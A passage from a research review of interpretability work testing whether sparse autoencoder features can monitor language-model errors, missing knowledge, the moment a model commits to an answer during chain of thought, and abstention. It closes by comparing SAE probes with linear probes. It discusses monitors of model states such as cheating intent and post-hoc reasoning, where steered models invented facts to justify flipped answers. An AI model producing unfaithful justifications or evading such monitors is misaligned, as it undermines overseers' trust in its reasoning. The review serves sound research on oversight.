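The confounded features were also the best of the three types at predicting errors. A classifier that used just three of them, from layer 18 of Llama, predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.787. The incorrectness features predicted errors at close to chance at every layer, and they also had little effect on Llama's answers.

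The researchers used the three-feature classifier to decide which answers to withhold. Llama answered 61.9% of the 7,021 test questions correctly. When they kept only answers with at least a 60% estimated chance of being right, accuracy rose to 81.3% on the remaining 52.8% of questions. They withheld the other 3,312 answers, about 1,330 of which were right.

For comparison, Llama could also abstain by choosing a fifth option, "I don't know". It then answered 91.2% of the questions with an accuracy of 63.7%. The classifier's accuracy of 81.3% was higher mostly because it withheld far more answers. At a similar coverage of 89.6%, the classifier's accuracy was 66.0%, about two points higher than Llama's.

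Plain output entropy would probably have worked at least as well, since its AUROC on the same questions was 0.805, slightly above the classifier's. However, the researchers did not test abstention based on an entropy threshold, and a method with a lower AUROC can still do better at a particular coverage. As with the rivalry score, there is no evidence here that the features add anything to entropy. Their one clear advantage is that they are available at layer 18 of 32, before the model has finished computing its answer.

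### Dense features and output entropy

Some of the features most closely related to uncertainty may be dense features, which are active on a large share of tokens. Researchers usually discard these features, which can look like a failure of sparsity. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that many of them have a function, and link one class to regulating output entropy. When they removed the directions that dense features occupy and trained new SAEs, fewer dense features appeared. This suggests that the density comes from the model's activations and not just from the way SAEs are trained.

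A model can change its entropy without changing its preferred answer. Suppose two answers have scores of 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 88% and 12% and an entropy of 0.53 bits. Halving both scores gives 73% and 27% and raises the entropy to 0.84 bits, but the model still prefers the first answer. A feature that controlled this scaling would affect the output and be a good monitor for uncertainty, but it could still contain little information about whether the preferred answer is correct.

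Sun and colleagues also found that dense features tend to form pairs with opposite directions. A monitor that reads only one member of a pair could miss half the variation, just as a feature in Bal's toy model was never active on one of two opposite variables.

### Known and unknown entities

A model can lack knowledge about a subject without being uncertain in its output, so a feature for missing knowledge could provide information that output entropy doesn't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for such features using basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they excluded cases in between.

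For each SAE feature, they calculated a separation score from its activity on the last token of the entity's name:

separation = share of unknown entities on which it is active − share of known entities on which it is active

For example, a feature active on 90% of unknown players and 15% of known players scores 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. The paper reverses the subtraction to find features for known entities. To find general features, it ranks each one by its lowest score across the four types of entity and excludes those active on more than 2% of random tokens.

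In Gemma 2 2B, the features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers and worked for all four entity types. The top feature for known entities was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while the top feature for unknown entities was active on the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the invented "20 Angry Men". Titles of songs released after the models' training data ended activated the unknown-entity features more often.

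Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the model using SAEs trained on the base version. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse almost every question in a set of 100 about unknown entities. It even declined to give LeBron James's birthplace. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly. In one case, the model gave a birth date for Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously said it had no information about.

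The steering vector was about twice as long as the activation it was added to, so the result is weak evidence about what the features normally do. In a more convincing experiment, the researchers altered every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that the model could no longer write along the unknown-entity direction. Refusals fell sharply, which suggests that the model uses this direction, or one that overlaps with it, when it refuses. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

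They also found a plausible mechanism. In these models, some attention heads in later layers copy facts from an entity's name to the token where the answer begins. These heads normally pay less attention to unknown entities than to known ones. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention to the name even when the entity was known, and strengthening the known-entity feature increased it. More attention to the name would make it easier for the model to retrieve facts about the entity.

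A model may recognise an entity, such as a film, and still answer a question about it wrongly, for example by misremembering the director. Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for features that predict errors in the chat version of Gemma 2B, using only questions that the model had tried to answer. The best feature was more active before wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it responded to phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. This makes it a plausible sign of missing information, but the researchers did not compare it with output entropy.

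### A replication on a larger model

In 2026, Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, repeated the search for entity features on Qwen3.6-27B, a model with about ten times as many parameters as Gemma 2 2B. The features again worked best in the middle layers. The table compares the best single feature with a linear probe at distinguishing known from unknown entities:

| Signal | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
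|---|---|---|
| Best SAE feature (layer 31) | 0.814 | 0.731 to 0.898 |
| Linear probe (layer 32) | 0.887 | 0.823 to 0.941 |

Vicentino describes the two methods as statistically indistinguishable. Their intervals overlap, but the probe could easily be better by several points, and a larger test would be needed to find out.

Changing the best feature had no detectable effect on whether the model refused appropriately. Vicentino then ablated 200 features together, about 0.3% of the dictionary. The effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than that of ablating random groups of 200, but it did not show successful control over refusals, because the model was making more things up. By Claude's grading, incorrect answers about known entities rose from 62% to 77%, while correct ones fell from 8% to zero.

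Random ablation is therefore an inadequate control by itself. It can show that the chosen features matter more than random ones, but not whether ablating them improves the model's judgement or damages its recall. The evidence fits general damage to recall just as well as it fits Vicentino's conclusion that the features form a circuit that induces hallucination. The initial accuracy of 8% is also surprisingly low for entities the model supposedly knew. The study is one author's work on one model, and it is better evidence for Ferrando and colleagues' result on detection than for how these features affect behaviour.

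### Answers that go beyond their documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system finds documents related to a question and gives them to a language model to use in its answer. The model can still contradict the documents or add details they do not contain. These errors are easier to define than factual errors in general, because the documents determine what counts as supported.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a detector for such answers called RAGLens:

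1. They run a model on the documents, the question and the answer, and encode the activation at every token of the answer.
2. For each feature, they keep its highest value anywhere in the answer.
3. They select the 1,000 features whose values carry the most information about whether people labelled an answer as unsupported.
4. They fit a model that learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results.

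The last step lets each feature raise or lower the score by a different amount at different strengths, and it shows how much each one contributed. The table compares RAGLens with the best alternative for which Xiong and colleagues report an AUROC:

| Model and benchmark | RAGLens | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, RAGTruth | 0.841 | 0.746 |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 0.876 | 0.795 |
| Llama 2 13B, RAGTruth | 0.896 | 0.850 |
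| Llama 2 13B, Dolly | 0.857 | 0.842 |

RAGLens did best in all four comparisons, although its lead in the last was small. The alternatives included output entropy, prompts that asked a model to judge the answer, and other methods that use activations.

The SAE is probably not the main reason for this success. When Xiong and colleagues replaced the SAE features with raw activations and kept the rest of the method, the results were about equally good if they used many coordinates. With only a few, SAE features did better, which makes them convenient for explaining a decision. In Llama 3.2 1B, the detector also worked better with the encoder's values before the cut-off that makes them sparse. Accuracy on one benchmark was 69% before the cut-off and 56% after, so the cut-off had removed useful information.

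The detector's performance on other datasets depended heavily on its training data. With Llama 2 7B, a version trained on RAGTruth, which covers several tasks, had an AUROC of 0.80 on the summarisation benchmark AggreFact and 0.76 on TofuEval, a benchmark of meeting summaries. A version trained on AggreFact scored 0.83 on new examples from AggreFact but only 0.53 on RAGTruth. The features it used apparently reflected something about AggreFact's errors or texts that did not apply elsewhere.

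### HalluSAE and an audit of its features

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, study factual errors in Gemma 2 9B. They compare hallucination to a phase transition in physics, in which a system changes abruptly from one state to another. Their measure of "energy" is the squared distance between a list of feature strengths f and the average list μ for factual answers:

E = ‖f − μ‖²

The difference in energy between hallucinated and factual answers was small up to layer 22, then rose steeply from layers 23 to 35, which the researchers interpret as the transition. But activations usually get larger in later layers, and squared distances would grow with them even if nothing abrupt happened. The comparison with physics is best treated as a metaphor, though these layers were useful for detecting hallucinations.

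Within them, Chen and colleagues scored each feature by how much it should favour a wrong answer over the right one:

score = strength × (overlap with the wrong answer − overlap with the right answer)

Each overlap is between the feature's direction and the vector that produces an answer's first token. A feature with strength 2 and overlaps of 0.3 and 0.1 scores 0.4. The researchers kept the 100 highest-ranked features and trained a linear classifier on them.

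HalluSAE reached an AUROC of 0.929 on test questions from HaluEval, compared with 0.844 for the best alternative, HaloScope, which uses raw activations. On TriviaQA, which was not used in training, its lead was much smaller, at 0.804 to 0.789. An appendix gives HalluSAE's TriviaQA score as 0.840 instead, a discrepancy more than twice the size of that lead. Chen and colleagues call the features causal but never change them in the running model. The score they give a feature measures only its direct effect on the output, and later layers can add to or cancel that effect.

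Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, changed features of this kind in Gemma 3 1B and 4B. They used multiple-choice questions from eight datasets, with three prompt formats and several option orders. They first looked for features that predicted errors, then screened out those that depended too much on the prompt format, the option order, the letter of the correct answer or the type of text.

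For the remaining features, they measured how interventions changed the margin, which is the score of the right answer minus that of the strongest wrong one. If the margin rises from −3 to −2, the right answer has gained on the strongest wrong one, but the model still answers incorrectly. Intervening on features selected from the question and the options shifted the margin more than intervening on random active features, and corrected more wrong answers. However, interventions rarely changed the model's answer. The direction of the effect also varied with the prompt format and the order of the options, even though neither changed the meaning of the question.

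Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE to their questions. It predicted errors, and its features had large effects on the margin, but changing them did not significantly increase the number of corrected answers. Most of the features its classifier used (95.5%) failed the contamination screen.

That figure overstates the contamination. The screen ranks features on four kinds of contamination and rejects any feature in the worst fifth on any one of them. If the four rankings were independent, 59% of ordinary features (1 − 0.8⁴) would fail. The adapted method also favours features that promote one answer letter over another, so many of the features it selects were bound to depend on letters. The audit shows that a feature can predict errors and influence the output without offering a reliable way to correct those errors. It does not show that the original HalluSAE features are equally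 contaminated, because HalluSAE used free-form answers and a different model.

### Predicting errors without causing them

A feature may predict errors well even if ablating it changes nothing. Suppose a model answers 100 hard questions and 100 easy ones, and gets 60 of the hard ones and 10 of the easy ones wrong. One feature is active on every hard question and no easy one. The difficulty of the questions causes both the errors and the feature's activity, so the feature predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.77. But later layers never use the feature, so ablating it would leave all 70 errors in place.

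A feature can help detect missing knowledge or an error even when there is no evidence that it influences the model's response. The entity feature in Qwen3.6-27B distinguished known from unknown entities fairly well, but steering it had no detectable effect on refusals. One RAGLens feature in Llama 2 13B became active only when the model was already writing unsupported opening hours, which was too late to have caused the mistake but early enough to flag it. The incorrectness features in Llama are a poor example because they barely predicted errors.

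Another RAGLens feature, in Llama 3.1 8B, may help prevent the errors it predicts. It was active just before unsupported numbers and dates, such as on "of" in "at the age of" when the documents gave no age. The model still invented an age when Xiong and colleagues set the feature to zero, but wrote "an unspecified age" when they strengthened it. They suggest that the feature reflects the model's awareness that the detail may be unsupported. The evidence is a couple of hand-picked examples, but it shows why one shouldn't assume that suppressing a feature that predicts errors will reduce them.

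A feature may contribute to an error even if ablating it has no effect, because several features may represent the same variable, as several neurons can. The experiments on incorrectness features tested them individually, only at the last token and only on multiple-choice questions. Ablating them together, at earlier tokens or during longer answers, could have a larger effect.

For a monitor, it matters more that the relationship holds on new data. In the example above, the feature would stop predicting errors if the model learned to answer the hard questions or started making mistakes on easy ones. RAGLens trained on AggreFact failed in this way on RAGTruth, regardless of what its features did inside the model.

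A monitor can also help to correct errors without changing any features. Xiong and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B the detector's result and asked it to revise its answers. In a sample of 45 answers that people checked, the share with hallucinations fell from 71% (32 answers) to 62%, and to 56% (25 answers) when the feedback also marked the suspect words.

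## Can features show that a model has committed to an answer?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model may settle on its answer long before the text states one. A monitor that detected this point could let developers stop the model early and save computing power. It could also show which part of the reasoning came too late to affect the answer.

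### A definition that researchers can measure

A model has committed at the earliest point after which it would always give its final answer if someone stopped it and asked. To find this point, researchers cut off the chain of thought at several places, add a prompt such as "The answer is", and record what the model says. On a question with four options, these forced answers might be:

| Tokens written | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
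|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | B | B | B | C | A | C | C |

Suppose the model then writes its final answer, C, at token 130. The forced answer is first C at token 60, but it changes at token 80, so the model commits at token 100. That is 30 tokens before the written answer, a distance called the lead. More frequent checks could move the commitment point earlier or later.

The definition can only be applied in hindsight. At token 40, three forced answers in a row are B, and nothing in them shows that the model will later switch to C. A live monitor would need another signal that differs between the three early Bs and the two final Cs.

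Researchers must also stop the model. If it always picks the most likely next token and they let it continue, it will reproduce the same text from any point and arrive at C, even from token 0. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that this would make every model look committed from the start.

Studies differ in how clear a model's preference must be to count as a commitment. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) compares the options' scores at five checkpoints and treats the model as committed to an option once that option takes a lasting lead. By this measure, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, had committed to its wrong answer by the midpoint of its reasoning in 33.8% of its errors. But the leads could be small. A quarter of the way through, the wrong option averaged 0.285 and the right one 0.266.

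### Decodable, settled and willing to answer

An answer can be decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the model's activations better than chance, before the model has settled on it. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 90% of questions with some property and "no" to 90% of those without it. A probe that detects the property would predict the answer with an AUROC of 0.9. Because the probe detects a property of the question, it would do just as well if the model made its decision entirely during the chain of thought.

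Some papers, including those below on abstention features and stated confidence, instead use "commitment" to mean choosing to answer rather than abstain. This is separate from settling on a particular answer, because a model could choose to answer before it has selected an answer, or select one and then abstain.

### Evidence for early commitment

The evidence on when a model commits to an answer comes from forced answers, output probabilities, probes, and a language model trained to describe activations, and none of it comes from SAE features.

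Zhang and colleagues used output probabilities. At each token, they calculated

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

where each P is the probability that the model would state that verdict next. They counted the model as committed once δ favoured the final answer by at least 2 and the preferred answer no longer changed. A δ of 2 means 88% for "yes" and 12% for "no".

They asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct whether the sum of four numbers was even and required the verdict at the end of a five-line response. Across three versions of the task, the verdict came after 41 to 54 tokens on average, and the model committed 17 to 20 tokens earlier, about 60% of the way through. When asked which of two sums was larger, the model gave its verdict at about token 37 but committed 31 tokens earlier, almost at the start of the response. It was right only 84% of the time on this task, and it also committed early to some wrong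 answers.

Some of this lead may be trivial, because a response that has already given the total as 26 has practically answered the question, even if software looking for a verdict wouldn't find one yet. With templates designed for cleaner detection of the verdict, the lead was shorter but still positive.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked even earlier, at the last token before the chain of thought begins. They trained linear probes there to predict the eventual answers of five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on four yes-or-no tasks. The AUROC was above 0.9 for 14 of the 20 model-task pairs. It was at least 0.988 on the tasks of spotting anachronisms and judging whether social behaviour was acceptable, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, the task on which reasoning generally improved accuracy most.

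They then steered the models along the probe's direction, which often flipped the answer, and did so more often than steering in random directions at right angles to it. The models sometimes invented facts to support the new answer, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Because the researchers steered at every token after the prompt, the experiment shows that the direction can influence an answer while the model reasons, but not that the model's state before reasoning had already fixed the answer.

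Another of their experiments shows that an answer can be decodable without being settled. Replacing the chain of thought with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations, so the models mostly didn't need their written reasoning. Yet on anachronisms, where the probes were almost perfect and the answers were fairly stable when the reasoning was removed, a chain of thought containing a deliberate mistake changed more than half of every model's answers.

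*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, July 2026) provides much weaker evidence. Jo asked the open-weight model Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Driving is the only sensible answer, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses. Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, on 22 of the responses. Given activations from just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" for 15 of the 22, compared with 4 of 23 readings from unrelated text.

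The oracle usually output "walk" whichever answer followed, doing so for 10 of the 16 responses that recommended walking and 5 of the 6 that recommended driving. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that longer reasoning occasionally overrides it late. That is possible, but an output of "walk" immediately before the model writes "drive" doesn't show which answer the model has committed to. The results also depended heavily on how the oracle's question was worded. Even when the activations included the written recommendation to walk, the oracle identified it in 2 of 16 cases when asked an open question and in 11 of 16 when offered the two options. The study has a single author and covers one question and one small model.

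### Evidence for late commitment

Writing out the steps of an addition problem can make a model's answer more accurate, which suggests that the model has not always settled on its answer before it begins to write. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) found that Olmo-3-7B-Instruct was 6.2 percentage points more accurate when it wrote out its steps than when it gave only the sum. Two versions of the model from earlier in its training also answered more accurately when Dalton gave them these steps than when they used steps they had written themselves.

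In another experiment, Dalton blocked the model's attention to two steps, one that calculated a carry and one that used it, and let the model continue. This changed the relevant digit of the answer more often than blocking two random steps did, although it also disrupted other digits. The evidence is indirect because it shows that the model uses what it writes, but not when its answer stops changing.

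Forced answers can agree before the model has settled on one. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) tested a rule that stops a model as soon as several forced answers agree, like the three Bs in the example. Over 684 chains of thought, the answers at that point were right 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% when the models finished. Two different prompts, applied to the same unfinished text, produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the chain of thought and 16% of the time in the final third. An early forced answer therefore often depends on the prompt used to extract it, and it would be wrong to treat it as something the model already holds.

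Probes have a related weakness. A chain of thought that weighs several options has to name them, and just before it names one, the activation must contain whatever the model needs to write that name. A probe may detect this upcoming word and appear to detect a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two by training one probe to predict the next option the model would mention and another to predict its final answer. They applied both just before the model mentioned a wrong option, using only responses that ended correctly:

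| Model | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

The probes almost always identified the option that was about to appear but barely beat chance on the final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy on the final answer was 18% sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. A researcher who looked only at that last position would conclude that the model had committed to an answer, but the probe might only be detecting the next word.

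A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing. Han and colleagues found that their probe could recover an artificial answer signal at a tenth of its full strength, but it might still miss a real decision that takes another form. They also report an opposite result in Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode on and questions from MMLU, where the final answer was much easier to read than the next mention. The model, the task and the type of probe all changed at once, so it is unclear which change reversed the result.

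The results probably conflict because the tasks differ in how much reasoning they need. Models can often recognise an anachronism immediately, and probes can read the answer before any reasoning. Long addition and the artificial puzzles used by Han and colleagues require several steps. Writing out the steps improved the answers on addition, and probes could barely read the puzzle answers until shortly before the model wrote them. The same contrast appears within Cox and colleagues' results, where probes did worst on logical deduction. A single typical moment of commitment is therefore unlikely to apply to all questions.

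### One SAE for direct and reasoned answers

Researchers use SAE features to study whether a model reaches its answer in the same way with and without a chain of thought. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used five open models and existing SAEs for them. For each question, they applied the same SAE at the answer position both when the model answered directly and after it had written its reasoning, so the two results can be compared feature by feature.

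If features 1, 2, 3 and 4 are active in the direct answer and 2, 3, 4 and 5 after the reasoning, the shared features are 2, 3 and 4. The overlap is 3 out of 5, or 0.6. To find out whether the shared features matter, the researchers ablated them in the direct answer and measured the drop in the answer's probability:

Δp = p before ablation − p after ablation

A fall from 0.8 to 0.3 gives a Δp of 0.5. The shared features accounted for nearly all of the active features' effect on the answer, while ablating the same number of features active only in the direct answer did almost nothing. The effect usually peaked in the middle to late layers.

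The degree of overlap was a weak predictor of the size of this effect. Cases with above-median similarity between the two sets of features were only 8% more likely than average to have an above-median Δp. Researchers therefore can't infer from similar features alone that those features drive the answer. In a case study, some influential shared features had labels that matched nothing in the written reasoning.

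A high Δp is doubtful evidence that the chain of thought is faithful, though Wang and colleagues interpret it that way. If a model settled on its answer immediately and then wrote a justification that played no part in the decision, the features behind the answer would probably be active whether it answered directly or after reasoning. Ablating them would lower the answer's probability, so Δp would still be high. The study also included only questions on which the direct and reasoned answers agreed, which excludes every case where the reasoning changed the answer. A high Δp shows that the two answers depend on shared features, but not that the stated reasons produced either answer.

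### Features for answering or abstaining

In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) describe "commitment" and "abstention" features in LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, a model that answers questions about images. They gave it multiple-choice questions with an extra option, "Unanswerable", and made some unanswerable, for example by swapping the image or removing the right option. They defined commitment features as those more active when the model answered correctly, and abstention features as those more active when it correctly chose "Unanswerable".

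The steering method Dr. No strengthens three abstention features and suppresses three commitment features while the model reads the prompt. It steers more strongly when the abstention features are already active, which limits needless refusals. The table compares it with two alternatives. One withholds answers when an uncertainty score, such as output entropy, is too high. The other steers along directions taken from raw activations, without an SAE.

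| Test | No intervention | Best uncertainty score | Steering without SAE | Dr. No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA | 35.2 | 37.3 | 38.2 | 38.7 |
| MM-UPD: right option missing | 24.6 | 41.3 | 25.9 | 30.2 |
| MM-UPD: options don't fit the question | 37.2 | 49.4 | 40.0 | 45.5 |
| MM-UPD: question doesn't fit the image | 53.4 | 54.9 | 54.8 | 57.6 |

The UNK-VQA score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions. Each MM-UPD score is the percentage of question pairs in which the model answered the solvable version correctly and abstained on the unsolvable version.

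Dr. No beat steering without an SAE on all four tests, but by only half a point on UNK-VQA. It lost to uncertainty scores on two of the four, including by 11 points when only the right option was missing. The features also detected unanswerable questions, with a similar pattern. They did best when the question, image or options were incompatible and worst when the right option was missing. Hasanov and colleagues reasonably conclude that abstention has no single signal and that different kinds of unanswerable question need different features.

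Han and colleagues' warning also applies here. The researchers chose the features from activations at the last position before the model picked an option. A feature that is active there when the model is about to choose "Unanswerable" might represent a judgement that the evidence is insufficient, or it might only represent the upcoming choice. Its success on new benchmarks makes the second possibility less likely to be a complete explanation, but those benchmarks also ask the model to choose or state that it can't answer.

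### Features for the choice of language

A multilingual model must also choose which language to write in. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, traced this choice through the layers of Gemma 3 4B. They measured timing by layer as the model processed a single token, whereas the earlier studies measured it from token to token along a chain of thought.

They copied the activation at the last token of one translation prompt into the same position of another, one layer at a time. When the first prompt was for translation into English and the second for translation into a different language, copying at layers 15 to 16 switched most outputs to English. The sentence the activation came from didn't matter, and even an average over many sentences worked. The copied activation also transferred the content of its own sentence, but only from layer 17 onward. The choice among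 languages other than English mostly came later, around layers 22 to 24.

Changing SAE features did not reproduce the early switch. At the layer where it began, copying whole activations put 76% to 97% of outputs into English, while changing the language features left the figure at 0% to 5%, the same as with no intervention. The SAE reconstructed these activations well, but even the 50 most relevant features together could account for only about half the squared length of the single direction that caused the switch to English.

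Layers 24 and 25 showed the opposite pattern. Fifty features accounted for 91% to 95% of the difference between close relatives such as Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, yet changing them did not change the output language. This second failure is less informative, because copying the whole activation also switched only 6% to 7% of outputs. By these layers, the information that determines the language may be at other tokens. A feature could therefore be a good monitor of the language choice where it does not control that choice, and the earliest form of the choice could be hard to detect in features.

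The negative result for English also held in Qwen3.5-9B, but the SAE reconstructed that model's activations much less accurately. In Llama-3.1-8B, reconstruction was too poor to run the test.

### Features for hesitation and reflection

If features could show that a model is hesitating, the point where they turn off might mark when it commits to an answer. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length. They chose ten words typical of its reasoning, like "perhaps" and "alternatively", and gave each feature a ReasonScore. The score is high if the feature is much more active near these words than elsewhere and responds to many of them instead of just one.

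They examined the 200 highest-scoring features out of 65,536 and judged that 46 marked uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Amplifying some of these features improved results on difficult benchmarks. The abstract reports a gain of 2.2 percentage points on the maths benchmark MATH-500 together with 20.5% longer reasoning, but the two figures come from different features. The feature with the largest gain made responses only about 5% longer, and the feature that lengthened responses most gained 0.8 points.

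The most striking result was a rise from 53.3% to 66.7% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, or four more problems out of 30. The responses were slightly shorter than usual, so longer deliberation can't explain the gain. The researchers screened all 46 features on MATH-500 before choosing which to test further, and picking the best of many tends to exaggerate gains on that benchmark.

Ma and colleagues, who found that many supposed reasoning features respond to typical words, tested the same SAE. Of the 100 features they selected from it, 77 became more active when they inserted a few words into ordinary text in one test, and 59 did in another. None of the 40 remaining features they examined passed their search for counterexamples. However, they selected features by comparing reasoning with ordinary text, not by ReasonScore, so they did not specifically test Galichin and colleagues'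 46 features. ReasonScore could be even more prone to selecting features that respond to typical words, since it is designed to find activity around particular words.

The steering gains are also inconclusive, because a feature that only makes the model write "wait" more often could raise its score by prompting another check. Ma and colleagues point to earlier work in which simple changes to a model's wording improved results on such benchmarks.

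The decisive test of a hesitation feature as a commitment monitor would be to compare it with forced answers. If the feature marks real indecision, forced answers should change more often after it is active, even in text without hesitant words. A feature that only tracks vocabulary will miss changes in the model's answer that come without such words, and it will raise false alarms when the model writes "perhaps" long after its answer has stopped changing.

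### Stated confidence and the decision to answer

The simplest way to find out whether a model is committed to an answer is to ask how confident it is. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence helped predict whether four models would abstain, even after accounting for their output probabilities. However, stated confidence was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

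*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, June 2026) tested this more directly. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. Later, it saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran calculated one AUROC for how well confidence predicted this decision and another for how well it predicted correctness, then subtracted the second from the first to get the gap.

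In four models that answered without a chain of thought, the median gap was 0.13 when they rated their confidence on a ten-label scale, 0.20 when they gave it as a number, and about 0.02 for output probabilities. The pattern for stated confidence also held in four reasoning models.

Stated confidence could show a gap like this even if it were only an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model's estimate is poor, and it abstains whenever the estimate falls below 70%. Its confidence would predict abstention perfectly and correctness badly. To address this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that output probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model would answer, but it predicted correctness barely better than chance. Kumaran interprets the remainder as a readiness to commit. It could also be a mistaken belief that the answer is right, which would affect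 the decision in the same way and be just as unrelated to correctness.

Kumaran also studied the activations of Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, using directions in activation space rather than SAE features. Right after the model answered, and before it saw the option to abstain, its activations predicted whether it would later abstain better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. The directions for abstaining and for correctness were almost at right angles. Steering Gemma 4 along a direction for stated confidence changed how often it abstained.

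A monitor built on such a signal would mainly show whether the model will keep its answer. Output probabilities were better for finding errors in the models that answered without a chain of thought, with an AUROC for correctness of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence stated in labels.

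## Do feature-based monitors beat simpler ones, and what do AI companies use?

In several of the experiments above, output probabilities predicted errors at least as well as features did. Output probabilities don't reveal states such as harmful intent or an attempt to cheat on a task. For those, the obvious simpler alternative to features is a linear probe on raw activations.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes

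The broadest comparison comes from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, and whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, they ran Gemma 2 9B on the texts and took the activation at the last token, at layer 20. They built an SAE probe in three steps:

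1. Encode the activations with a Gemma Scope SAE.
2. Keep the 16 or 128 features whose average strengths differ most between the "yes" and "no" examples.
3. Train a logistic regression on those features alone.

The baselines were five ordinary classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression (the usual linear probe) and a small neural network.

With so many tasks and methods, some SAE probes would beat the other methods by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose the method with the best AUROC on validation data for each task, then tested it on new data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, they chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes made average performance slightly worse.

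Plentiful data leave little room for features to help, so the researchers also tested four harder conditions:

| Condition | What they changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Imbalanced data | 5% to 95% of examples are "yes" | No average gain |
| Noisy labels | Up to half of the training labels corrupted | No better than logistic regression |
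| Shifted data | Test texts translated or altered, 8 tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the tests with noisy labels and shifted data, the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because the validation examples would have misled the hypothetical practitioner.

The most surprising result is on shifted data, where a feature for a concept became much less reliable after a superficial change to the text. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A feature labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature was more active on the English version than on any translation, and inactive on the French one. Its label did not indicate that it detected an English phrase.

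An SAE probe could also fail on shifted data because it relies on irrelevant features that happened to fit the training examples. To test this, the researchers had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their labels were, then dropped the least relevant. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, far less than the probes lost under the shift. Most of the loss therefore came from relevant features that did not carry over to the shifted data.

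These findings contradict an earlier report from Anthropic researchers, which found SAE probes slightly better than ordinary ones. That report used a single dataset, and its SAE probes took each feature's maximum across all tokens of a text. Its ordinary probes likewise took the maximum of each coordinate of the raw activations. These maxima make a poor baseline because single coordinates of the residual stream have no particular meaning.

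Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced the apparent advantage, then removed most of it by training a better ordinary probe. When SAE probes and ordinary probes both used only the last token, SAE probes did better on 2.2% of the datasets. When the SAE probes used every token and the ordinary ones still used only the last, the figure rose to 19.6%. The better ordinary probe scores every token and learns how much weight to give each one. When they added this probe to the comparison, SAE probes did better on 8.7%.

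The main results also held on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope SAEs. Newer SAE designs may eventually do better. Across eight types of SAE for Gemma 2 2B, probes using the more recent ones performed slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Why the raw activation is hard to beat

An SAE computes its features from the activation and nothing else. The features can't contain any information about a text that the activation lacks, but they can easily contain less. The SAE from the worked example, with three features and an offset of −0.5, shows how. Suppose that harmful requests produce the activation (2, 0.3) and harmless ones produce (2, −0.3):

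- On (2, 0.3), feature 1 is active at 1.5 and the other two are inactive.
- On (2, −0.3), feature 1 is again active at 1.5 and the other two are again inactive.
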